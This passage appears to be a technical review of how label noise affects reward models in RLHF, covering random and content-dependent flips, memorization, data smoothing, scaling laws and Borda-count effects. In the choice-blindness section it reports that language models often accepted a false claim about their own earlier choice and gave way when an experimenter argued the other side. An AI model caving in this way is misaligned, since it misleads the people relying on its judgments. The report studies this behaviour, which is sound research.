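Flip rates of this order may be realistic. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, are noisy. If this noise consisted of random flips at a rate of 0.25, the roughly 160,000 training pairs would carry no more information about reward gaps than 40,000 clean ones.

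### A bound for well-separated data

Im and Li prove a guarantee with the same dependence on the flip rate. It covers DPO and two related losses on a simplified task. Each prompt is a point on a high-dimensional sphere. The points form two clusters, and the preferred reply depends only on which cluster the prompt belongs to. Labels then flip at random, with the clean labels as the reference. With $N$ training examples, the error on new examples stays close to zero as long as

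$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. Because the constant is unspecified, the formula doesn't give a tolerable flip rate for any particular dataset, but it does show how the tolerance changes. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples brings the tolerated rate nearly eight times closer to one half. Loosening the clusters from $\gamma = 2$ to $\gamma = 1/8$ moves it 8.5 times further away. In terms of data, the number of examples has to grow at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, apart from logarithmic factors.

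Whether the error is close to zero also depends on the clusters. The bound on the error is a constant times $e^{-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))}$, where $d$ here is the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions, the exponent is about −102 at $\gamma = 2$, which makes the error negligible. At $\gamma = 1/8$ the exponent is only about −0.75, so the bound guarantees very little.

Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that do or don't express a given trait. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the original labels. The model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart on average for a willingness to make acausal trades, but only 5.1 apart for a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy began to fall steadily at a lower flip rate on the less separated trait. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated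 the statements further and stayed accurate at higher flip rates, while a 3B model separated them less and lost accuracy at lower flip rates.

The same flip rate can be harmless or damaging, depending on how well the model's features separate the preferences before training starts. The persona task also suits averaging about as well as any task could, because every label helps locate the same boundary between two clusters. A comparison of two page-long answers involves accuracy, tone, completeness and other qualities, but each label gives information about only some of them.

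### Flips that arrive together

Flips can be equally likely on every pair without being independent of each other. Suppose a reward model learns about one feature from 1,000 pairs, and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped. If the flips are independent, the share of flipped labels will almost certainly fall between 16% and 24%. Now suppose a parsing fault reverses labels in whole batches of 100, and each batch has a 20% chance of being reversed. Each label still has a 20% chance of being flipped, but there are only ten independent draws, so at least half of the labels will be flipped in about 3% of datasets.

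Im and Li expect their guarantee to weaken if an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, even when the corrupted share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. They also suggest that the theorem covers examples with different flip probabilities if $\varepsilon$ is set to the average probability. That seems safe only when the probabilities are unrelated to the features, because the same number of flips could push in different directions or all in the same one.

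For random flips to average out, the flip rate has to be below one half among the pairs from which the reward model learns a particular feature. An overall rate below one half doesn't ensure this. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4, then a common choice of labeler, judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each, and sorted the pairs by the reward gap that a trained reward model assigned them. GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's human labels 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. Collecting more GPT-4 verdicts on pairs like those in the bottom fifth would therefore not have brought a reward model closer to the human labels. Part of the pattern may come from the sorting, because the reward model had been trained on the same human labels, and a mistaken label can shrink a gap that would otherwise be wide.

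### A response that appears in one comparison

Plentiful data doesn't help if none of it bears on the response in question. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a minimal example with three responses. The true score is 1 for response 1 and 0 for the other two. The dataset compares response 1 with response 2 a thousand times and with response 3 only once.

The thousand labels determine the first gap accurately. The single label favours response 3 with probability 0.27. If it does, training to convergence raises response 3's score without limit, as happens with any perfectly consistent labels. A policy that maximizes the proxy reward then chooses response 3, even though it is worse than response 1. The thousand other labels cannot correct this, because none of them involves response 3.

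Ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness can cause this failure on its own, and random flips at a rate of 0.1 raise the probability only from 27% to 32%. Flips matter far more when the rare response is clearly bad. The answer that recommends a hot wash is four points worse than the short answer about the jumper, so it would win a single comparison 1.8% of the time without flips and 11.4% with them.

The gap can grow without limit in theory, but it grows more and more slowly. Under plain gradient descent on that one label, widening the gap from 0 to 4 takes about 21 times as much training as widening it from 0 to 1, and reaching 8 takes about 1,100 times as much. Training may therefore end well before the scores become absurd. But any gap above zero is enough for the rare response to rank first.

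Zhu and colleagues also explain why more data does not fully solve the problem. For any fixed problem, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the dataset grows. But for any dataset size $n$ above 500, there is some three-response problem in which the fit fails badly with a probability of at least 9%. In that problem, the rare comparison makes up $1/n$ of the data on average, so it is expected to appear once however large $n$ is. Preference data may well behave like this, because a larger dataset covers new topics and styles, some of which will also appear only once.

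When a reward model learns from shared features, random flips are least likely to average out for rare features. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 features that each occur in one pair, and an unflipped label always favours the better side. At a flip rate of 0.1, the only label for about 100 of those features would be wrong. If each feature occurred in three pairs, most of the labels would be wrong for about 28 features.

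### Repeated passes over frozen labels

The expected slope is an average over all the verdicts a labeler might have given, while a frozen label is only one of them. This makes no difference on the first pass through the data, because every label is new to the model and flips on different pairs can offset each other. On the second pass, the same pairs carry the same flips, so the model can lower its loss by memorizing the labels, which does not improve its scores on new pairs.

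Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for why stopping early helps. If all scores start out equal, a single gradient step gives each response a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-response example, response 1 wins about 731 of its thousand comparisons with response 2, so its net total is about +461 after the unlucky loss to response 3. Response 3 has only +1, so it ranks far below response 1. The scores are still crude, because response 2 has about −462, far below response 3, although the two are equally good.

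Their method, iterative data smoothing, allows longer training by changing the labels as it goes. After each epoch, a full pass through the data, it replaces every label with a blend of the old label and the model's own prediction:

$$y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\sigma(d)$$

Here $\beta$ is a step size, unrelated to the KL coefficient, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.7 for language models. Suppose a flip wrongly records B as the loser, but the model has learned from the rest of the data that A has only a 20% chance of beating B. After one epoch, the label for A falls from 1 to 0.44, which correctly puts B slightly ahead. If a response appears in only one comparison, the label drifts towards one half before the response's score has moved far.

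Zhu and colleagues prove that the blending process stops changing only when every label is one half and every reward gap is zero. Blending still works because the scores of frequently compared responses settle near their correct values long before then.

To test the account, Zhu and colleagues used a 6B reward model as the gold reward, drew Bradley-Terry labels from it for the HH-RLHF pairs, and trained reward models of 125M, 1B and 3B parameters. With ordinary training, test loss began to rise after one or two epochs, while with smoothing it kept falling. On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training barely reduced test accuracy, yet policies trained against the two kinds of reward model still differed clearly in gold reward, so stable accuracy does not rule out a problem. Zhu and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the variance of the labels but allow that bias may contribute.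 Their experiments cannot separate the two in human data because a model generated the labels.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examined which labels a reward model memorizes by training 25 copies of a 1B Llama reward model on different subsets of two human preference datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. Each pair was in the training data for 20 copies and absent for the other five. Memorization is how much more probability the model gives to the recorded preference when it has trained on the pair than when it hasn't.

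Validation accuracy was highest after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, and fell to 63% and 69% by the third. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, which suggests the model was memorizing individual pairs. Even so, the two extra epochs lowered validation accuracy by only two or three points.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorized most strongly on pairs where people had a large preference for one response, although one might expect more memorization on close calls, where general rules are least useful. They suggest that training can safely widen the gap between the two responses' scores on strong-preference pairs and so lower the total loss. On PRISM, the training loss included a term that requires wider gaps for stronger preferences, which may account for part of the effect. The pattern was similar on COMMUNITY, where the loss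 had no such term, although preference strengths there were estimated from other users' choices.

The model also memorized exceptions to the patterns it had learned. It favoured long and compliant responses, so it predicted a preference for a brief answer or a refusal poorly unless it had trained on that pair. Flipped labels often create such exceptions. If the better response is also longer, a flip records the shorter one as the winner, and the model cannot distinguish this error from a real preference for brevity. Repeated training passes would then teach it both. This is an inference, because Verhoeven and colleagues added no flips and used labels from people. They also trained only about 2% of their models' parameters, which tends to reduce memorization, so full training might show more of it. A smaller rerun with a 3B model gave closely matching results.

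### More comparisons, with and without noise

The largest test of averaging comes from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026. It asks how much gold reward a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons when its KL divergence from the starting policy may not exceed $K$. In the paper's theoretical model, where gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the gain is at most

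$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\rho M)\}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean, and $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. If the number of relevant comparisons, $\rho M$, rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the ceiling rises only from 3.9 to 4.9 standard deviations. Reaching the higher figure would take a KL budget of about 12 nats. Best-of-16, at 1.8 nats, cannot gain more than 1.9 standard deviations however good the labels are.

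The same ceiling applies when the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise, because noise cannot make labels more informative. A well-chosen dataset still achieves growth of the same order, $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, with a constant that depends on the noise level. The proof compares every response in a fixed set with every other and scores each by its share of wins. With 300,000 comparisons, the set has 774 responses and each is compared with the 773 others, so a single wrong label changes a response's share by about a tenth of a percentage point, whereas response 3 depended on one comparison.

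The experiment lacked this protection. A 70B reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers drew 600 responses and split them into 300 separate pairs. Each response appeared in only one comparison, so random flips could average out only through features that responses share. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold reward each proxy achieved on 128 new prompts, using best-of-N with N up to 8,192. They also reweighted the same samples to approximate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

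With noiseless labels, peak gold reward followed the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve closely. The share of variation that the curve explained ($R^2$) was 0.992 for the 0.6B proxy under best-of-N, 0.989 for the 1.7B and 0.972 for the 4B. With the frozen Bradley-Terry labels described earlier, it was 0.951 for the 0.6B proxy and 0.963 for the 1.7B. The reweighting method gave 0.947 and 0.953. The paper reports no noisy runs for the 4B proxy. At 0.6B with noise, a curve in $\log M$ fitted slightly better than one in $\sqrt{\log M}$, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out and the predicted curve to show clearly.

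These results are good evidence that reward models keep improving with more data even when a third of the labels contradict the gold ranking. They are weaker evidence about how much worse the noise makes the models, because $R^2$ measures how well the points fit a curve and would be the same if every gain were half as large.

The slow growth suggests that losing data may do little harm at this scale. If random flips at a rate of 0.25 acted like a fourfold cut in the number of comparisons, going from 100,000 relevant comparisons to 25,000 would lower the theoretical ceiling by about 6%. At a rate of 0.4, the cut would be 25-fold and the ceiling would fall by about 14%. But these figures assume near-tied pairs. On clear pairs, random flips are equivalent to a larger cut, and the study's Bradley-Terry noise was much milder there. Also, although the noisy labels were frozen, training made only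 one pass through them, so the proxies never trained on the same wrong label twice.

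## How much random flipping reward models tolerate in experiments

Researchers measure a reward model's tolerance for random flipping by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in part of a public dataset, training on the result and testing the model on untouched pairs. The measured tolerance depends heavily on the metric. In one experiment, swapping about 16% of labels halved the average reward gap, while swapping 20% lowered pairwise accuracy by only 2.5 points.

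### Accuracy on held-out pairs

In an early test across several datasets, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback (AI-generated labels), LMSYS (votes from a public chatbot comparison site) and SafeRLHF (safety comparisons). They flipped each training label with a fixed probability, treating the original labels as correct. They concluded that accuracy was largely unaffected until 30–40% of labels were flipped. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept with 30% flips.

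| Dataset | OPT, 350M | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 chat, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing gets half the pairs right. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing retains 71% of it. On that assumption, the 95.4% in the table means an accuracy of 66.8%, which preserves 84% of the model's advantage over guessing. The 78.9% means an accuracy of 55.2%, which preserves about a quarter. So most entries support the conclusion of Shen and colleagues, but the 7B base model probably failed to learn most of what it could have learned from HH-RLHF.

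### Why calibration can improve

Shen and colleagues also found that as they flipped more labels, the predicted probability that the better response would win moved towards 0.5 for every model and dataset. The flip formula predicts this shrinkage. Accuracy held up because the probabilities moved closer to 0.5 before the rankings began to reverse.

One measure, calibration error, even improved with flipping. It is the average difference between the probabilities a model predicts and how often the predicted outcomes occur. For reward models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, it fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of the labels flipped.

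Random label flips can make a reward model less accurate but better calibrated. Suppose a model gives its favoured response a 95% chance of being better but is right only 75% of the time. Its calibration error, the gap between those two figures, is 0.20. Under the flip formula, training on labels with 30% random flips would lower the 95% to 68%. If accuracy fell to 72%, the calibration error would be 0.04.

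Shen and colleagues count each pair in both orders, so the first response wins exactly half the time. A model that gives every response a 50% chance of winning would therefore have no calibration error, even though it would be useless for choosing between responses.

Flips improve calibration only if the model was already overconfident. If it had been right 95% of the time when it predicted 95%, lowering the prediction to 68% would have created an error of 0.27. The drop in calibration error on RewardBench suggests that the original models were overconfident there. A developer could have reduced that confidence without flips by dividing all the scores by a constant greater than 1, which wouldn't change the rankings.

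### Choice blindness as a source of swapped labels

In the first experiment in Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions*, published in March 2026, fifty participants chose between pairs of AI responses. On four trials each, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They noticed only 9% of the swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

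Wu then told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. For most of the models, the reasons they had given were still in the conversation. When Wu removed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models gave way far more often when the experimenter argued for the other response and asked them to reconsider, with a median rate of 91.4% among the 13 models with valid data.

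A pipeline that stores the labeler's first verdict avoids this problem, but one that asks the labeler to confirm or explain its verdict in a second turn could introduce flips, particularly if the question hints at the answer.

### Accuracy and the reward gap

Wu tested how swapped labels affect training by randomly swapping the labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. The reference was again the dataset's original labels. Wu trained two kinds of reward model for one pass over the data: DeBERTa (86 million parameters, five runs per swap rate) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters, three runs per swap rate).

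DeBERTa's accuracy on 8,552 test pairs fell by 0.9 points when 10% of the training labels were randomly swapped, 2.5 points with 20% swapped, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%. With half the labels swapped, accuracy was no better than chance, so 17.4 points was the largest drop that random swapping could cause. The drop was about a quarter of that with 30% swapped and a twentieth with 10%.

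The average reward gap shrank much sooner. Wu fitted a curve to the gaps and estimated that they halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The DeBERTa figure is close to what the flip formula predicts, which is that a pair with a 90% preference loses half its gap at a swap rate of about 19%, and clearer pairs lose it sooner.

The Gemma figure is harder to explain, because under the formula even the closest pairs lose half their gap at 25%. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust. Another possible explanation is that common optimizers rescale their steps, so a smaller average gradient doesn't necessarily produce a proportionally smaller gap in a single pass. Wu's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

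### What accuracy misses

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so shrinkage that leaves the order intact does not affect it. It can also hide changes in the order. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, yet its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. These figures are consistent with about 6.1% of pairs going from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some pairs would change order between any two training runs, so the swaps did not cause all of these changes.

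Errors in the test labels make measured accuracy even less sensitive. If 25% of test labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model scores 75%, and a ten-point loss in true accuracy lowers the measured score by only five points. HH-RLHF may be about that noisy, in which case the 4.5-point drop with 30% swaps corresponds to a true drop of about nine points.

The distribution of confidence changed more visibly. DeBERTa was confident and correct on 39.0% of test pairs when it trained on the original labels, and on almost none when 50% of the labels were swapped. Random flips made the reward model less confident, which is fairly reassuring because the share of pairs on which it was confident and wrong didn't increase.

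Statistical tests can detect the damage before it is obvious from accuracy. McNemar's test compares two models by counting the pairs that each ranks correctly and the other gets wrong. It detected the damage in 64% of Wu's comparisons when 10% of labels were swapped, and in all of them when 20% were. But the test needs a model trained on clean labels for comparison, and a developer who had clean labels would use them to train the reward model.

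Accuracy is still informative about differences between reward models. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that accuracy was the best predictor of how well people liked policies trained with different reward models. For that comparison, the team used DPO to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each reward model and collected 12,190 human votes on the results, as described in LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. Standard DPO needs to know only which response is preferred, so a smaller gap between two responses' rewards would do no harm there if the better response still scored higher. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the gap matters too, so good accuracy is weaker evidence of a good policy.

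### Does noise make reward models favour length?

Wu argues that reward models rely more on superficial features as labels get noisier. The Pearson correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with either 10% or 20% of them swapped, and 0.29 with 30% swapped. In the main text, Wu reports a correlation of 0.39 with 50% swapped and concludes that a model trained on pure noise orders responses by length.

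However, the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, so it can't be compared directly with the Pearson correlation of 0.16. The appendix reports a Pearson correlation of 0.15 for 50% swaps, slightly lower than with the original labels. Wu attributes this to scores being compressed towards zero, but shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't change a Pearson correlation. The appendix also says the Spearman correlation peaks at 50% swaps, so length may well influence the ranking most there. Even so, a correlation of 0.39 is moderate, and length would account for only about 15% of the variation in rank.

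The rise up to 30% swaps is better supported. It may occur because length is easy to detect, so a model can still pick it up when the evidence for subtler qualities has become too weak. This can't explain the result at 50%, where the labels no longer favour longer or shorter responses. Any preference for length there must come from the pretrained network, the training process or chance patterns in the swaps.

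Length bias also occurs without added noise. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and found that problems with length persisted despite earlier work to fix them.

### Swapping the closest or the clearest pairs

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels after choosing the pairs by reward margin instead of at random. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins almost destroyed the signal in both reward models, while swapping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. After the small-margin swaps, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, compared with 23% after the large-margin swaps and 20.4% after 30% random swaps.

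Wu's explanation is that reward models learn most from close calls. But the Bradley-Terry loss gives a reason to expect the opposite result. The loss is largest when the model confidently disagrees with a label, so a swapped label should push the model harder on a clear pair than on a close one. And if two responses are nearly equal in quality, swapping their label loses little information.

The result would make more sense if small margins often came from pairs that were hard for the model to rank, even though one response was clearly better. Swapping those labels would remove most of the evidence about the qualities the model had yet to learn. Wu didn't test this, and the experiment covers only one dataset.

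The test is also harsher than ordinary inconsistency. Wu reversed every label in the group, so the model was consistently trained on the wrong preference for those pairs. AI labelers disagree with themselves most on close pairs, but an undecided labeler picks each response about half the time.

### The quality of selected responses

Shrunken gaps and changed rankings matter only if they lead to worse outputs. Wu tested whether they do, using best-of-N sampling on 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small open model, wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Choosing from 64 moves the output distribution by at most 3.2 nats, so this is fairly mild optimization.

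Wu used the reward model trained on the original labels as the gold reward. Selecting responses with that same model raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped, and with 50% swapped, selection was practically no better than picking a response at random.

We can roughly estimate what happens in between from how often the reward models disagreed on the test pairs. If their scores are normally distributed, two models that disagree on a share $\delta$ of pairs have a correlation of $\cos(\pi\delta)$, and selecting with one captures about that fraction of the gain available under the other. With 10% swaps, DeBERTa's 11.3% disagreement implies that best-of-N keeps about 94% of the gain. The estimate falls to about 80% with 30% swaps and 20% with 50% swaps. Wu measured almost no gain with 50% swaps, so the other two estimates may also be too high. Even so, they suggest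 that random flips reduce the best-of-N gain much less than they reduce the reward gap, which makes sense because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

The gold model was trained on the same dataset as the proxies, so they probably share some of its errors. If the original labels favour long responses too strongly, longer responses will get higher gold scores even when they are no better. The proxy trained on unswapped labels is identical to the gold model, so it can't reveal overoptimization however strong the selection is. Wu's results measure how closely each noisy model's choices match the original model's, but they don't show how much of the difference a human reader would notice.

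Wu also notes that every proxy's scores rose as N grew, even for the proxy trained on 50% swaps, and calls this an illusion of optimization. The scores would rise even if a random number generator were the reward model, because the highest score among 64 responses can't be lower than the highest among the first 32. A rising proxy reward therefore doesn't show that responses are improving. The gold score stayed flat here rather than falling, so this isn't overoptimization in the usual sense.

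### Random replacement and shifted grades

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested noise on a larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters. It learned from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people graded each comparison from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). The model also learned how wide a reward gap corresponds to each grade, using a loss other than Bradley-Terry.

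In one test, the researchers replaced a share of the labels with grades drawn at random from the seven levels. If the original label favoured one response, the new grade favours the other with probability 3/7, is a tie with probability 1/7 and otherwise favours the same response. The equivalent flip rate in the table counts each tie as half a flip. The last two columns show accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences and style.

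| Labels replaced | Reversed | Made into ties | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32.1% | 10.7% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

At 25% replacement, the model matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench, although the paper describes performance at this level as matching the baseline. At 75% replacement, the model still had about two thirds of its original advantage over guessing on RewardBench.

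Scores on individual categories were erratic. On RewardBench's Reasoning category, the model trained with half its labels replaced scored 61.9%, while the one trained entirely on random labels scored 66.8%. Random labels contain no information about reasoning, so the higher score must come from chance or from a bias that happens to suit those test items. A good score in one category is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has withstood noisy labels.

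In the other test, the researchers moved a share of the grades one level up or down, with equal probability, and left a grade unchanged if the move would have taken it off the scale. Scores hardly changed. Even with every grade subject to a shift, the model scored 84.6% on RewardBench and 64.7% on RM-Bench.

A one-level shift can't reverse a preference. It can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but not into "slightly worse", so the flip rate is zero at every level of corruption. If a pipeline stored only the preferred response, most of these shifts wouldn't change the stored data.

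The paper calls this systematic shift noise, a model of annotators who misjudge the strength of their preferences. But the shifts go up and down equally often, so they average out except at the ends of the scale. The test doesn't cover errors that consistently favour one position. For example, an annotator who consistently graded the first response one level too high would turn some ties into preferences for that response and some slight preferences for the second response into ties.

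In the shift runs, RewardBench accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% even though no label changed direction. The 3.9-point drop at 25% random replacement is about as large as that range, so the noise may not have caused it.

### Why there is no single threshold

Whether flips reverse a ranking depends on how large the reward gap is compared with the error in the model's estimate of it. The table shows how often the model ranks a fairly close pair correctly if random flips multiply the average learned gap by $1-2\varepsilon$, while the error from limited data stays the same size and follows a normal distribution.

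| Gap divided by typical error, without flips | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 79% | 66% | 58% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 95% | 79% | 66% | 50% |
| 5 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% | 84% | 50% |

When the gap is five times the typical error, accuracy looks unaffected until about 30% of labels are flipped and then falls quickly, much as Shen and colleagues found. When the gap equals the typical error, accuracy declines from the start. Quadrupling the amount of relevant data halves the typical error and moves a pair from the first row to the second. The apparent threshold therefore depends on the amount of data, how clear the preferences are and how well the model's features capture them. A dataset usually contains pairs of all these kinds, so its overall accuracy curve is a mixture of the rows.

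Shen and colleagues' results vary between datasets, as this would suggest. With 30% of labels flipped, the 7B base model kept 94.6% of its best accuracy on LMSYS but only 78.9% on HH-RLHF. Predicted probabilities also collapsed towards 0.5 sooner on these two datasets than on the others, which the researchers take as a sign that HH-RLHF may have contained more noise before any labels were flipped. Accuracy can hold up well even when the probabilities collapse early, as it did on LMSYS.

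The evidence on model size is mixed. In the same study, the 7B base model kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the 350M model on all four datasets. The chat version of the 7B model did much better on HH-RLHF, but its developers had already used part of that dataset to train it. Wu, however, found that the reward gap held up better in the larger model. Wu notes that production reward models often have between 7 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, and may either tolerate more noise or learn subtler shortcuts that hide the damage. The 8B model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* is near the bottom of that range, but it was trained with a different loss and dataset, so its results don't isolate the effect of size.

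The kind of noise also matters. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, gold reward kept improving with more data even though 33.6% of labels contradicted the gold ranking. This doesn't show that reward models tolerate about 30% random flips, because the labels had Bradley-Terry noise, which, unlike random swaps, rarely flips the clearest pairs.

Finally, a stated swap rate leaves out the errors that were already in the dataset. If a share $\varepsilon_0$ of labels is wrong at the start and an experimenter swaps a share $s$ at random, some swaps correct existing mistakes, so the total is

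$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0 + s - 2\varepsilon_0 s$$

Wu puts the original noise in HH-RLHF at 10–15%, based on a reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. That estimate seems low, because two labelers who each err independently 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time. For agreement to fall to 63%, each would have to err about 25% of the time, which is in line with the estimates that Im and Li cite. Part of the disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion, for which there is no correct label.

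If 25% of a dataset's labels are wrong at the start, randomly flipping 30% of all its labels brings the share of wrong labels to 40%. If a reward model can still learn at that level, its measured tolerance will be 30%. On a dataset that starts with only 5% of its labels wrong, the same model could tolerate 39% flips before the share of wrong labels reached 40%.

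## What is learned when flips depend on the content of the pair

AI labelers' mistakes tend to depend on the content of the pair, and a reward model cannot distinguish a recurring mistake about some kind of content from a real preference about it.

The flip formula still works for each pair if the flip rate varies from pair to pair, as Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) assume in *When Human Preferences Flip*. If the rate exceeds one half for some kind of pair, the target gap for those pairs has the wrong sign, even when the overall flip rate is low. Suppose the shorter response is better in 15% of pairs, and the labeler wrongly picks the longer one 60% of the time on those pairs but errs only 5% of the time on the rest. The overall flip rate is only 13%, but where the shorter response is better, adding labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. It is wrong 75% of the time with 11 labels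 per pair and 98% of the time with 101.

A biased labeler's labels can even fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. In the wine-stain example, the short answer is two points better than the page-long one. Suppose the labeler adds a point for every 100 words, and the long answer is 300 words longer. The labeler then treats the long answer as one point better and picks it 73% of the time. A reward model that scores quality plus one point per 100 words matches these label probabilities on every pair, so it reaches the lowest possible loss. Unlike the score gaps implied by randomly flipped labels, these gaps add up across pairs. Only labels from a source without the same bias would reveal the error.

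### A principle read in two ways

An ambiguous principle can produce this kind of error. Suppose a labeler follows reading A of the principle in 40% of its verdicts and reading B in the other 60%. Reading A prefers response 1 with probability 0.99. Reading B prefers response 2 with probability 0.6, so it still picks response 1 four times in ten. The share of labels for response 1 is

$$0.4 \times 0.99 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.636$$

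The reward model learns a gap of 0.56 in favour of response 1. Reading A is less frequent than reading B, but it determines the direction of the gap because the labeller almost always picks response 1 under A and is split nearly evenly under B. More labels would only bring the estimate closer to 0.56.

The outcome also depends on whether the pipeline samples the labeler's answer or records the more probable one. If it records the more probable answer, reading A always produces a label for response 1 and reading B always produces one for response 2. Response 2 then wins 60% of the labels, and the learned gap is 0.41 in its favour. This reverses the preference learned from sampled answers, even though the labeler, principle and mix of readings are the same.

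Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such an influence hidden context, meaning anything that affects the verdict but is missing from the reward model's input. They studied it in HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful response. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above a safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7% and the combined model on 25.1%.

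Siththaranjan and colleagues also detected the mixture by training models that predict a range of scores for each response, then measuring how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explained. With one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two together.

### The Borda count

With three responses, mixed readings can change which one comes first even though the majority is right on every pair. Suppose 60% of verdicts follow the order X, Y, Z, and 40% follow the order Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of the labels against both Y and Z, and Y always beats Z. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels on the three pairs scores Y highest, with X 0.31 points below Y and Z 1.24 points below X.

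| Response | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% |
| Y | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 70% |
| Z | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 20% |

The average in the last column is the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by this average when labels are unlimited and every pair is equally common. Y loses narrowly to X but gains more from always beating Z. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failings of Borda voting, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other head to head.

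If the 60% reading is intended, 40% of the labels are flipped in each of X's two comparisons and none are flipped between Y and Z, for an average of 27%. Random flips at 40% on all three pairs would have kept X first, with average win rates of 60%, 50% and 40%. Fewer flips do more damage here because they all count against X.

The frequency of Z determines whether X or Y ranks first, although neither reading ranks Z first. Munos and colleagues showed that when one policy writes both responses in each pair, the ranking depends on each response's average win rate against that policy's output. In this example, Y ranks above X only if Z makes up more than a fifth of the output. A policy that had learned to avoid Z would produce comparisons that put X first.

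Ranking Y first is a sensible compromise if both readings of the principle are legitimate, because Y is first or second under both, while X is last under one of them. It is an error if the 40% reading is a misunderstanding of the principle, but the labels are the same in both cases.

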